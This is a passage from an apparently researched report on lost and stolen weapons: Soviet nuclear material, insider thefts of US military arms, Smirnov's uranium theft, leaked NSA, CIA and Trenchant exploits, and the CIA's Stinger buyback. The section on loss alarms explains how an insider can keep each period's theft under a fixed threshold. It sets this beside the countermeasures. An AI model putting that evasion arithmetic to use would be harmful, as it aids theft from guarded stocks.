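Kazakhstan also had bomb material outside its warheads. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the country's north-east held about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, left over from a Soviet project to make submarine fuel. It was enough for roughly two dozen bombs, and it was kept in a storeroom with a padlock on the door. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how Andy Weber, an American diplomat, learned of the uranium in 1993 through contacts he had cultivated in Kazakhstan.

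Project Sapphire, the operation to remove the uranium, began in early 1994, when an American engineer visited the plant and took samples. These confirmed that the uranium was about 90 percent enriched, suitable for a bomb. The American and Kazakh governments then agreed to remove it, and the United States made sure that Russia would not object.

In October 1994 a team of 31 Americans flew to the plant with their own equipment. They spent about a month measuring the uranium and packing it into 448 shipping containers. Three military transport aircraft flew it to the United States in November, and trucks took it to a secure government site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for later dilution into reactor fuel. Kazakhstan received roughly $25 million in money and aid as compensation. The two governments kept the operation secret until the uranium had arrived.

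### Why the warheads stayed under guard

Money, the explanation Americans most often give, accounts for only part of what happened. The tactical warheads were back in Russia by May 1992, before the Nunn-Lugar programme had delivered much. Money mattered more in the following years, when it helped persuade Ukraine and Kazakhstan to give up the weapons they still had and paid for much of the destruction of missiles and silos. The United States also spent heavily in Iraq, but most of the money arrived after the looting was over.

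In the first months, it probably helped more that a single organisation stored the many thousands of warheads and tracked each one. Iraq's munitions were spread so widely that the invaders did not know how many there were or where they all were. Warheads are also much less attractive than rifles to ordinary looters, who can use or sell a rifle the same day.

The most important factor in keeping the Soviet nuclear arsenal secure was probably that its guards stayed. Russia claimed the arsenal at once, so the officers of the 12th Main Directorate still had a chain of command and a state to serve, even when it paid them late. The guards at Albanian and Iraqi depots had neither. The Soviet Union's conventional weapons went through the same collapse with less protection. The departing army left tens of thousands of firearms in Chechnya, and Russian troops later sold missiles to the guerrillas there.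 The nuclear units were therefore a special case in a military that was not unusually disciplined. They had selected personnel and the close attention of two governments.

Political agreement explains where the strategic warheads ended up. Without it, Ukraine might have kept some of them, perhaps under good guard. Agreement also made outside help possible, since American teams could enter Ulba only because Kazakhstan wanted them there and Russia did not object. In Iraq and Libya, no remaining authority could have made such an agreement for the whole country.

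These explanations are hard to separate, because the Soviet warheads are the only such case and had all of these advantages at once. Afghanistan suggests that a successor government matters even without outside money or a friendly agreement. The Taliban have received no help guarding the weapons they captured, yet they appear to have kept better control of them than anyone did in Libya.

### What remains uncertain about nuclear material

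Much less is known about the uranium and plutonium outside warheads. The Soviet Union held hundreds of tonnes of this material in factories, research institutes and naval stores. To protect it, the state relied more on closed cities, armed guards and surveillance of workers than on accurate measurement. Some plants kept unrecorded surpluses to cover months when production fell short. So nobody had a reliable starting inventory, and a theft from an unrecorded surplus would not show up as a loss.

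At least one stock of highly enriched uranium disappeared in much the same way as the weapons in Albania. Scientists fled a physics institute at Sukhumi, in the breakaway Georgian region of Abkhazia, during the 1992–1993 war. When Russian inspectors reached the institute in 1997, the uranium was gone. Estimates of the amount range from about 650 grams to two kilograms, and nobody has publicly accounted for it.

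Since the early 1990s, police in several countries have made about 20 known seizures of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, some of it stolen by staff. The largest well-documented seizure, in Prague in 1994, was of 2.7 kilograms. International inspectors treat about 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb. The count leaves out any smuggling that went undetected, and some of the seized material may have come from larger stocks that investigators never found.

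American-funded teams spent two decades installing fences, cameras and radiation detectors at Russian nuclear sites and improving the sites' accounting. This work made new thefts harder, but it could not reveal what had disappeared before the first proper count. Russia let the original Nunn-Lugar agreement expire in 2013 and ended most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security at the end of 2014. Since then, outsiders have had few ways to check whether the equipment still works.

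## How do insiders steal and sell weapons?

Insiders, such as an armourer who sells rifles or an engineer who takes uranium, can steal in peacetime, when the government is functioning and weapons are locked up. Many of the best-documented cases come from the United States, where court files and journalists have made much of the record public.

### How many guns the US military loses

The Associated Press built its own database of missing military firearms for *AP: Some stolen US military guns used in violent crimes* (2021) because the Army and the Air Force could not readily say how many they had lost. Its reporters obtained hundreds of criminal case files and property loss reports through freedom of information requests, and added internal military analyses and data from small-arms registries. Where they could, they left out weapons lost in combat or accidents such as aircraft crashes. They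 counted at least 1,900 firearms lost or stolen between 2010 and 2019.

The armed services' own figures were inconsistent. Navy data showed 211 firearms lost or stolen over the decade, and Marine Corps data showed 204. The Air Force released no data. The Army pointed to its criminal investigation records, which showed 62 missing rifles and handguns from 2013 through 2019. Two internal Army memos covering the same years gave a total of 1,303, with theft as the main cause. The Army replied that the memos included some combat losses and recovered guns, and might count some guns twice. Those entries would have to make up 95 percent of the memos' total to bring it down to 62.

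The Pentagon said that in 2020 it could account for 99.999 percent of its firearms. The US military has roughly 4.5 million, so about 45 would have been missing. The Associated Press count averages 190 a year, or about 0.004 percent. Both rates are low, but a single gun can do a lot of harm. In 2018, police in Albany, New York, recovered an Army pistol that criminals had used in four shootings. Army records still listed it as in transit between two units at Fort Bragg, 600 miles away.

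These figures count only losses that somebody noticed. The Army learned that the Albany pistol was gone only because police chased the man carrying it. Of 45 firearms investigations in the Navy and Marines, 55 percent ended with no suspect and the weapons still missing. The totals also do not separate insiders from burglars, so nobody can say what share of the guns insiders took. Most of what is known about insiders' methods comes from the ones who got caught, who were probably less careful than the rest.

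Official assurances that thefts are rare can be hard to verify. During a 1992 audit, Pentagon officials told GAO that documented thefts of supplies were relatively small, but physical counts had found losses of about $2.5 billion and unexpected gains of $1.8 billion. Errors that large in both directions could hide a great deal of theft. GAO's *Inventory Management* (1994), an audit of handheld missiles, describes an informant's warning that nine Stingers had been moved to a spot in an Army depot where thieves could easily collect them. An investigator found them there. The Pentagon later said that staff had a plausible explanation and that no missiles were missing, but it could not produce any documents from the investigation.

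Congress responded to the Associated Press findings by requiring the Pentagon to report lost and stolen weapons every year. The War Horse (2024), a news outlet that covers the military, found that the Pentagon had filed the reports but classified them at a low level, which kept them from the public. The requirement was due to expire that year. The Senate's draft defence bill would have extended it to 2029 and required losses to be reported within 72 hours, but the House version had no extension. In May 2024, 31 pistols were reported missing from Fort Moore, a base in Georgia.

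### How soldiers sell what they steal

Armourers, who look after a unit's guns, are often junior soldiers on their first posting. According to the Associated Press, stolen weapons reach the public through direct sales, pawn and surplus shops, and websites.

The most serious recent case involved Andrew Amarillas, a Marine corporal and ammunition technician at Camp Pendleton in California. In a plea agreement dated 20 November 2026, he admitted stealing one to two million rounds of ammunition, several Javelin guided anti-tank missile systems and some rocket launchers between 2022 and 2025, according to Xinhua's *Ex-U.S. Marine admits to stealing millions of rounds of ammunition, weapons* (2026). He recruited at least three other Marines to help him move the goods and falsify paperwork, and made dozens of trips to take the goods to his home in Arizona.

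The Military.com article *Camp Pendleton Marine Known as 'Andrew Ammo' Indicted for Stealing Javelin Missile* (2026) describes how investigators built the case against Amarillas. He sold to two buyers, who passed the goods to at least two Arizona companies. Undercover officers bought ammunition from both companies and traced its lot numbers to supply points where Amarillas had signed for it. He had also signed for a Javelin on 13 August 2024, which federal agents seized from an Arizona house almost 14 months later. The base's records identified him once investigators had the stolen goods, but neither article mentions the base's own counts raising an alarm. When agents arrested him in March 2026, he was training for a possible posting as an embassy guard.

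A second group of thieves was caught through its sales. Four soldiers at Fort Cavazos in Texas supplied Benjamin Alvarado, a civilian dealer who began buying from soldiers there in January 2017, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Killeen man, former soldiers sentenced for buying, storing, selling stolen U.S. Army equipment* (2025). In August 2021, Army investigators found him selling gas masks like those reported stolen from the base. They recovered more than 24,000 items, including weapons parts and body armour, according to the IRS release *Killeen man and former soldiers sentenced for multimillion dollar Fort Cavazos equipment theft conspiracy* (2025). A judge sentenced Alvarado to ten years in March 2025. Officers also steal equipment. In August 2025, an Army captain at Fort Stewart in Georgia pleaded guilty to taking more than $150,000 worth of loaders, generators and tools and selling them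 on sites such as Facebook Marketplace, Army Times (2025) reported.

Selling stolen goods publicly exposes thieves because investigators can buy the goods and trace them. A thief who keeps the goods or passes them to one trusted buyer leaves much less evidence.

Some soldiers have sold weapons to the people they were fighting, as Russian troops did with shoulder-fired missiles in Chechnya. Mark Kramer, in a passage Schroeder quotes, mentions that they sold at a discount, which makes sense for sellers who had paid nothing and wanted to get rid of the evidence quickly. The sales followed years of disorder in the Russian army, with the defence ministry reporting about 4,000 cases of conventional weapons missing from depots in 1992 and nearly 6,500 in 1993. Kramer lists the guerrillas' sources but not how many missiles came from each. The shoulder-fired missile that Chechen fighters used to shoot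 down a Russian transport helicopter in August 2002, killing more than 100 people, could have come from any of these sources.

### How Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of uranium

Leonid Smirnov was a chemical engineer at the Luch Scientific Production Association, a nuclear research plant in Podolsk, near Moscow. (Frontline's 1996 interview with him is titled *Yuri Smirnov*, but its text calls him Leonid.) He had worked there for more than 25 years, and he weighed highly enriched uranium and kept the records of it. In 1992, prices in Russia rose much faster than his salary. He read a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium and decided to do the same.

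From May to September 1992, Smirnov repeatedly waited until his colleagues left the room, often for smoking breaks, and put a little uranium powder in a small vial. He carried the powder out of the plant and stored it on his balcony. Nobody searched bags, and there were no radiation detectors at the exits. Investigators later found that he had taken 1,538 grams, enriched to about 90 percent. Noelle Camp of Sandia National Laboratories, in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, puts the number of thefts at 25 to 30. That fits his account of vials holding 50 to 60 grams, since 28 thefts of 55 grams come to 1,540.

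The plant expected to lose some uranium because powder spills and builds up in pipes and equipment. Its rules allowed for an "irretrievable loss" of about 3 percent, which Camp considers unusually high. Smirnov worked neatly, lost less than that, and kept some of the difference. He estimated that he could take about 1 percent a month. If the 1.5 kilograms he took was 1 percent of the uranium that the plant handled over those months, the rules allowed for a loss of about 4.5 kilograms, three times what he took.

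Staff at the plant never noticed the theft. Smirnov stopped because he had passed the 1,200 grams mentioned in the article and was losing his nerve. He had no buyer and hoped to make at most $500, about two years' pay, to replace his refrigerator and stove. In October he set off for Moscow to look for a buyer. At the railway station he ran into neighbours whom the police suspected of stealing batteries from their factory, and officers arrested them all. (Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* instead reports that the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment.) When the police searched his bag, he told them it contained uranium. He received three years' probation.

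### Why small thefts escape an alarm

An alarm that compares each period's loss with a fixed limit like Luch's can catch a large theft, but someone who knows the limit can stay below it every time.

Suppose a plant normally loses between 1 and 2 kilograms of material a month, and investigates only when a month's loss exceeds 3 kilograms. An insider can take 0.9 kilograms every month without triggering an investigation, because the monthly loss never exceeds 2.9 kilograms. After a year the insider has 10.8 kilograms. In general, if the limit is T and the normal loss is at most L, a thief can take up to T − L in each period, or n × (T − L) over n periods.

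Lowering the limit reduces how much an insider can steal, but any limit below 2 kilograms would cause false alarms in months without theft, and staff who see many false alarms may stop taking them seriously. With a limit of 2 kilograms, an insider who measures the real losses can still take the difference between those losses and the limit each month. That averages half a kilogram a month, or 6 kilograms a year.

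Adding up losses over a longer period works better, because good and bad months partly cancel out. Suppose each month's normal loss is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 2 kilograms, independently of other months. A year's normal losses then average 18 kilograms, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 1 kilogram. The insider taking 0.9 kilograms a month would raise the average total to 28.8 kilograms, far outside the normal range. Even the more cautious thief would raise it to 24. But this works only if the plant knows its normal losses. If the thief does the weighing, as Smirnov did, or was already stealing when the plant worked out its normal losses, the plant can end up counting the theft as normal loss.

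Ammunition is similarly vulnerable because soldiers are supposed to use it up. The War Horse describes a small-arms training unit at Fairchild Air Force Base in Washington state that falsified records for explosives specialists who had missed their session on the range. The unit kept the unused rounds. An airman told an undercover investigator that the thefts were an open secret. Investigators discovered the thefts only while looking into a sergeant's social media posts about the 2020 election. Plastic explosive is even harder to track because a thief can break off small pieces and carry them out in a pocket.

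### Defences against insiders, and how well they worked

The 1994 GAO audit covered all 78 land-based sites where the US military stored its most sensitive handheld missiles. Most sites had adequate barriers against outsiders, but some lacked a required fence and others had alarms that did not work. GAO had already concluded that military stores were more vulnerable to their own employees than to intruders. GAO's 1997 follow-up, *Inventory Management*, found better records but some of the same security weaknesses.

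Two-person access prevents anyone from being alone with the material. Camp argues that this rule, together with a stronger security culture and better physical security, would probably have exposed or prevented Smirnov's thefts. At a weapons store, two-person access usually means two locks, with the keys held by different people. In 1994 GAO found that several sites opened their missile stores with one key, although the rules required two. In 1997 GAO described a contractor's site where one employee had the keys to the store, the fence and the outer gate, as well as the code for getting the alarm switched off. Army rules required two locks, but the looser Pentagon rules that applied to contractors allowed one. After GAO raised the problem, the Army command in charge ordered that contracts require two locks.

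The rule fails when the two people work together, which is more likely than random pairing would suggest because thieves choose their partners. If one person in a thousand is willing to steal, two people chosen at random will both be willing only one time in a million. But Amarillas recruited other Marines, and at Fort Irwin in California, military police officers stole 26 assault rifles and sold some to a street gang.

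Separation of duties means that the person who handles the goods does not also keep the records, so that a thief cannot hide a theft by changing the records. Smirnov did both jobs. In a 1993 audit of gun parts, GAO found thefts by members of the Michigan National Guard that had gone unnoticed for years. At the six sites it visited, the same person often did key jobs in both supply and repair, and weak computer controls helped to hide thefts. The Associated Press reports that four trigger assemblies that could make a civilian rifle fully automatic went missing from a Navy special boat unit. Investigators found that the armoury's inventory manager had been altering the electronic records.

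Vetting (checking a person's background, finances and loyalties) is most useful against people who arrive with bad intentions. Liam Collins joined the Marines while planning a neo-Nazi paramilitary group on an online forum, and allegedly stole body armour and rifle magazines for its members. The military has since added questions about extremist groups to its screening of recruits, according to The War Horse. A check at hiring would not have stopped Smirnov, who had served well for decades before his theft. Later checks might have found that he was short of money, but so were many of his colleagues in 1992.

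Exit searches can catch a thief who has already got past the other controls. In 1994 GAO found that guards thoroughly inspected unfamiliar vehicles but only spot-checked others leaving ammunition areas. During one spot check, the auditors saw a guard find two new boxes of ammunition hidden in a rubbish truck. The guard removed the boxes, let the driver go without questions and logged the find. Three years later, staff at one Army site were still not inspecting every vehicle that left, and the contractor's site had no guard available to check vehicles.

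Surprise inventories make it harder for a thief to prepare for a count by moving goods or changing the paperwork. GAO recommended unscheduled, independent counts, but it told the sites when it was coming for its own visits and asked storage managers to point out where the missiles were. The auditors opened about 1 percent of the containers and found one with no missile inside. Depot staff thought the missile had been destroyed, but they had no documents to prove it.

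By the 1997 audit, the services had started opening containers during maintenance checks. An Army official told GAO that inspectors chose the easiest ones to reach, so a thief could take missiles from the back of the store with little risk. Even a random check can miss a small theft. If 10 of 10,000 containers are empty, opening 100 at random has only about a 10 percent chance of finding one. Repeating the check every month with a new random sample would raise the chance to about 70 percent over a year.

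## What happened when the stolen weapons were software?

Opening a container can show that a missile is missing, but taking inventory can't show that someone has copied a software weapon, because the original is still there. The closest precedents for the theft of model weights are four sets of hacking tools that have turned up since 2016 outside the control of the intelligence agencies and contractors that made or guarded them.

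The most valuable of these tools were exploits, programs that use a flaw in other software to get into a computer or phone. An exploit for a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed is called a zero-day. Intelligence agencies build or buy zero-days and keep the flaws secret. If the maker learns of a flaw, it can issue an update, called a patch, that fixes it. The exploit then stops working on every device that installs the patch.

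### The NSA tools and EternalBlue

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted hacking tools belonging to the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and offered to auction more. It attracted few bids and gave much of the material away over the following months. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools.

The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, so they may have been outside the NSA's control for three years. Reuters reported in September 2016 that investigators were examining whether an NSA operator had left tools on a remote computer by mistake. According to that report, the agency learned of the mistake soon afterwards but did not warn the makers of the affected software, because it saw no sign of anyone else using the tools. Two people who worked for the NSA, Harold Martin and Nghia Pho, later went to prison for taking classified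 material home, but prosecutors did not accuse either of them of supplying the Shadow Brokers.

At least one other group had some of the NSA's methods before the leak. In 2019, the security company Symantec found that hackers widely linked to China had used versions of NSA tools since March 2016. Symantec thought the hackers might have rebuilt the tools from traces of an NSA attack. That would be closer to battlefield capture than to theft, since using an exploit can give the target a copy of it.

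The most damaging tool was EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to the *Washington Post*, the NSA used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning the tool had been lost. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

On 12 May a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files for ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, and the British health department later estimated that it cost the service £92 million. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

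NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence released it through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it destroyed data at companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. EternalBlue caused only part of that damage, because NotPetya also spread using passwords it found on infected machines.

### The CIA's Vault 7

Joshua Schulte was a programmer in the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, the unit that built the agency's hacking tools. In April 2016, after a long feud with a colleague and his managers, he copied backups of much of the unit's work. The CIA learned of the theft almost 11 months later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material as "Vault 7" on 7 March 2017. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered offenses involving child sexual abuse images.

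The CIA's own October 2017 review explains why nobody had noticed the loss. FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020) reports that the unit did not monitor its network. Staff shared administrator passwords and could use thumb drives without restriction, and the unit did not limit which of its tools each person could reach. In the review, the CIA also admitted that it had failed to act on warning signs about someone with access, according to SC Magazine. The news site IOL reported that the CIA might never have known of the loss without the WikiLeaks publication.

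Nobody noticed Schulte taking the data, and the lack of monitoring also meant the agency could not work out how much he had taken. Infosecurity Magazine's *CIA Report Slammed Agency’s Security as “Woefully Lax”* gives a range of 180 gigabytes to 32 terabytes, while The Hill's *Newly unclassified report finds CIA security failures led to massive 2017 breach* puts the upper figure at 34 terabytes. Even 180 gigabytes is larger than the weights of the largest LLaMA model.

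The disclosure caused the CIA to shut down some intelligence operations, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in security expert Bruce Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*. Prosecutors later put the cost to the agency at hundreds of millions of dollars. But nothing like WannaCry followed. WikiLeaks published mainly documents and held back most of the working code. The network equipment maker Cisco read the documents, found a flaw affecting more than 300 models of its switches, and released a patch by May. WikiLeaks did publish the code of one tool, Hive, that November. Researchers at the Chinese company Qihoo 360 reported in January 2023 that unknown attackers were using a modified version of it.

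### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

Trenchant, a division of the American defence company L3Harris, makes exploits for the United States and its close allies. It kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Peter Williams, an executive who had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, had access to everything on that network, including the activity logs.

In April 2022 Williams used a false name to approach Operation Zero, a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. He copied code onto a portable drive at Trenchant's offices in Washington and Sydney, according to the journalist Kim Zetter (2025) in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer*. He removed anything that identified him or Trenchant before sending it. He signed a separate contract for each of eight items, the first for about $240,000 and another for $2 million.

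Trenchant learned of the theft in October 2024, 30 months after the first deal, when the FBI warned it that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company had just promoted Williams to general manager, and he oversaw its internal inquiry. Like Leonid Smirnov, who kept the records of the uranium he was stealing, Williams was in charge of a check that might have caught him. The inquiry found no break-in, and Trenchant later fired one of Williams's subordinates, who denies taking anything.

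Williams recognised that a South Korean broker had code he had sold, but he still made at least one more sale to the Russians. In June 2025, days before his first interview with the FBI, he delivered an item under a $500,000 contract. Zetter reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that agents confronted him on 6 August with copies of the contracts and payment records, and he confessed.

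He pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025, and on 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, the contracts were worth up to $4 million, and he received $1.3 million of that.

The damage is harder to establish. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* gives the contractor's loss as $35 million. Zetter, in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*, traces that figure to Williams, who told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about that much. The court ordered him to pay the companies $10 million, on top of $1.3 million he had already agreed to pay. The companies' evidence is sealed, so outsiders cannot check either number.

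Both figures also measure lost business, so they leave out harm to people whose devices may have been hacked. The chief prosecutor in Washington said buyers had likely used the exploits against "numerous unsuspecting victims", according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. MeriTalk reported that the US Treasury found Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. The public record names no victims, and Williams's lawyer argued that he had chosen the tools least likely to cause harm.

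### Where did Coruna come from?

A week after the sentencing, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a kit of 23 exploits that together covered iPhones running versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google had tracked the kit through three successive users in 2025. In February a customer of a surveillance company was using it against selected targets. In the summer a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency. The phone security company iVerify estimated that the attack had affected at least 42,000 devices, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026).

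There is good evidence that an American contractor built at least part of the kit. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had done so. The two spoke anonymously but had known the company's iPhone tools. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify, said that native English speakers had written the comments in the code, which reminded him of in-jokes among American defence programmers.

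The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) analysed Coruna's code and concluded that the same author had written its core exploits and those used in Operation Triangulation, an earlier iPhone spying campaign. It also concluded that Coruna was a maintained successor, rather than a tool assembled from published exploits. Kaspersky had at first considered the public evidence too thin to link the two, since different programmers can exploit the same flaw. It had discovered Operation Triangulation in 2023, when its own employees were among the targets. The Russian government blamed the United States for that campaign, and the NSA declined to comment. Kaspersky did not name the author.

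How the kit got out is much less certain. Schneier relays speculation that a Trenchant employee sold it to Russia. Williams is the obvious candidate, but nobody has publicly proved the connection. The dates fit, since the newest iPhone software that Coruna attacks came out in December 2023, the month Williams signed his $2 million contract. But prosecutors have never said what the eight items were, or whether any of them worked on iPhones. The first user Google saw was a surveillance company's customer, which may have got the kit by some other route. Google called the route "unclear" and suggested that there is a market in second-hand exploits.

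### How long the losses went unnoticed

| Tools | From loss to discovery | From leak to mass use |
|---|---|---|
| NSA tools | Unclear; possibly three years before publication | 28 days for EternalBlue |
| Vault 7 | Almost 11 months | None known |
| Williams's exploits | 30 months from the first deal | None confirmed |
| Coruna | Unknown | About ten months from first sighting |

Neither the CIA nor Trenchant discovered its own loss. How long each took to find out depended largely on what the thief did with the files. The CIA learned of its loss as soon as the files were published, while Trenchant, whose files were sold privately, took much longer. Trenchant might have taken even longer if Operation Zero had not let the code reach another broker.

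Publication also makes a tool available to anyone, so mass use can follow quickly. The clearest example is WannaCry, which came 28 days after EternalBlue was released. A second iPhone kit, DarkSword, spread in a similar way in 2026. Researchers disclosed it in March, and within a week a newer version was on the code-sharing site GitHub, where criminals could adapt it (Pogorelec, 2026, *An Instagram ad was all it took*). Coruna seems to have passed privately from one user to the next, and it took longer to reach ordinary criminals. Four cases are too few to establish a typical delay, especially since they include only cases that came to light.

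### What patches fixed, and who stayed exposed

An exploit is useful only while its targets have the flaw, so a patch can reduce the value of every stolen copy at once, without anyone having to find the copies or the thief. The broker Operation Zero accounted for this risk in its contracts with Williams. It made some payments only if the code kept working, and in one case agreed to pay $10,000 a month for continued support. A stolen AI model does not depend on a flaw in someone else's product, so its developer has no equivalent remedy.

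Coruna had already lost much of its value when Google first saw it. In January 2024, 13 months earlier, Apple had fixed the newest of the browser flaws it used. That may be how such an expensive kit ended up with criminals stealing cryptocurrency. A government spying on a particular official needs an exploit that works on an up-to-date phone, but a thief can target whichever phones are out of date. If 98 percent of a billion phones had the latest update, that would still leave 20 million targets.

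WannaCry likewise struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch. Britain's National Audit Office found that the infected health service organisations were running Windows systems that were either unpatched or too old for regular support. Microsoft made a patch for the long-retired Windows XP freely available only after the attack had started. Owners of old iPhones waited longer. Apple released versions of iOS in 2023 and 2024 that fixed the flaws Coruna exploited, but phones too old to run those versions got the fixes only in March 2026, after Google's report, according to Malwarebytes' *Apple patches Coruna exploit kit flaws for older iOS versions* (2026). NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to reach patched computers, so one unpatched machine could endanger the rest of an office network.

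None of this works until the software's maker learns of the flaw. The US State Department described all eight items Williams stole as exploits for flaws that had no patches. A custodian that discovers a theft can warn the maker, but doing so also ruins the custodian's own copy of the tool. If the Reuters account is right, the NSA chose to keep the tools and say nothing for about three years. The CIA's review criticised its hacking unit for the related failure of not preparing "mitigation packages" in case its tools became public.

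Patches also don't take away what attackers have learned. Google warned that several groups now have advanced techniques from Coruna that they can combine with newly found flaws. Attacks have continued since. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to a single operation that ran between May and November 2026 and targeted people in over 47 countries. Its exploits came from the Coruna and DarkSword families, and opening the page behind an advertisement was enough to infect a vulnerable iPhone. Some of the DarkSword attacks that Pogorelec describes worked on iOS 18, which Apple released in 2024, so the phones exposed to those attacks were not especially old.

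## Can lost weapons be bought back?

A patch can make every stolen copy of an exploit less useful at once, but governments have no equivalent for a stolen missile. If they cannot seize it, they often try to buy it back. The best-known buyback (a programme that pays holders to hand in weapons) was the CIA's attempt to recover the Stinger missiles it had given to Afghan rebels.

### How many Stingers reached Afghanistan

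The CIA began supplying Stingers to Afghans fighting the Soviet army in 1986. By the time Soviet forces left in 1989, the rebels had reportedly used them to bring down nearly 270 aircraft, according to Schroeder.

Estimates of how many missiles the CIA supplied vary widely. *Blunders Alleged in Plan to Recover U.S. Stingers* (1994), a *Washington Post* report that ran in the *Roanoke Times*, gives about 1,000. *Ghost Wars*, Coll's history of the CIA's work in Afghanistan, gives 2,000 to 2,500.

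The CIA recorded serial numbers, so it knew fairly well how many Stingers it had handed over. It knew much less about where they went, because it sent them through Pakistan's intelligence service and kept its officers away from the front so that it could deny involvement. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The cias leaking pipeline* reported that Pakistani soldiers stole and sold weapons from the supply line. Rahul Bedi, a correspondent for *Jane's Defence Weekly*, told RFE/RL (2005) that some of the Stingers may never have left Pakistan. American officials said the rebels had to record every firing, but an arms dealer on the Pakistani border called this "propaganda" in the Christian Science Monitor's *As Afghan War Funding Dries Up, Weapons Flood Pakistani Market*.

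A meeting in Kabul in September 1996 showed how little the CIA knew. Gary Schroen, its station chief in Pakistan, met Ahmed Shah Massoud, who had been one of the most successful rebel commanders and was by then the Afghan defence minister. Schroen handed him a paper with the estimated number of missiles supplied, just over 2,000. Massoud wrote down that he had received eight. Coll reports that some American veterans of the programme found this unbelievable, but the CIA checked and concluded that Massoud was right.

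### What the CIA offered

The buyback, Operation Missing in Action Stinger, began in 1990, according to Schroeder. The Congressional Research Service (2006), which advises the US Congress, reports that the United States spent about $10 million on it in 1992. When that brought in few missiles, the CIA planned to spend another $55 million in the 1994 budget year.

According to the *Washington Post* report, the buyback budget of more than $65 million was about twice what the United States had paid for the missiles. That comparison is based on 1,000 missiles at roughly $32,500 each. If the CIA supplied 2,000 or more at that price, the budget was no larger than the original cost.

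The offers rose over time. *CIA Buying Back Missiles It Once Gave Away* (Schmetzer, 1992) reported that in December 1992 the CIA was willing to pay up to $70,000 for a missile, three and a half times its reported original cost of $20,000. Coll puts the going rate a few years later at $80,000 to $150,000. Pakistan's intelligence service made most of the purchases and earned a commission on each one, so it was paid to retrieve missiles it had distributed. The money ended up with warlords who were destroying Afghan cities, and by Coll's account it rivalled the rest of the US government's cash spending on humanitarian aid in Afghanistan in the mid-1990s.

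Many commanders still refused to sell. Abdul Haq, a well-known commander, told Schmetzer that a man lost prestige by selling a Stinger. Others wanted the missiles for the war. In January 1992 an official of Hezb-e-Islami, the faction thought to have received the most Stingers, told the *Christian Science Monitor*, "We still need them to fight." The CIA also faced competing bids from Iran and North Korea, the *New York Times* reported in 1993. Iran had already bought 16 Stingers in 1987, when the CIA was still giving them out.

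Schroeder argues that the rebels' struggle against the Afghan air force made them reluctant to sell, but Coll says commanders proved willing to sell, partly because aircraft played little role in the civil war. Both may be right about different years. The rebels faced a Soviet-supplied air force until the communist government fell in 1992, and Coll is describing the factional war that followed. Massoud, who was fighting for his survival in 1996, agreed to sell all eight of his missiles and to approach other commanders in the north. The Taliban drove Massoud out of Kabul less than a week after Schroen left.

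### How many came back

Official accounts of the programme were still classified when Schroeder wrote in 2007, and the published counts conflict. By March 1994 the CIA had recovered perhaps 50 or 100 missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015) says the programme recovered "only a few dozen" despite offers of $100,000 or more.

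Estimates of the missiles still missing suggest that more were bought back. The CIA thought about 600 were missing in 1996, but by 2001 common estimates had fallen to 200 or 300. Purchases could account for much of that drop, but so could missiles that fighters fired, broke or sold abroad. The later figures may also come from different guesswork.

The spending doesn't settle the question either. A few dozen missiles at $100,000 each would have cost well under $10 million, so either the CIA left most of its budget unspent, it spent much of the money on something other than missiles, or the count is too low. Coll's comparison with humanitarian aid suggests that the CIA spent more and therefore bought more missiles, but he gives no total.

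The buying resumed after the September 11 attacks. In October 2002 Dawn reported, citing one unnamed source, that American forces had bought 26 more Stingers through a Pakistani middleman for $120,000 each. In 2005 the Afghan intelligence service began another round of buying at a reported $150,000 per missile. The Himalayan Times' *Kabul to buy US-made Stinger missiles* reported that the service would buy them whether or not they worked.

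By then many of the missiles were probably too old to be reliable, although US officials tested some recovered Stingers and found them still usable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in ‘80s*. The missing ones seem to have done less damage than the US government feared. India blamed a Stinger for the loss of a helicopter over Kashmir in 1999, but as of 2005 no Stinger had brought down an American aircraft in Afghanistan.

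Jim O'Halloran, an editor at the defence publisher Jane's, told RFE/RL that the cash offers brought in very few Stingers but "all sorts" of other portable missiles. One farmer arrived with a handcart full of them and left in an expensive car.

### Did the payments push up the price?

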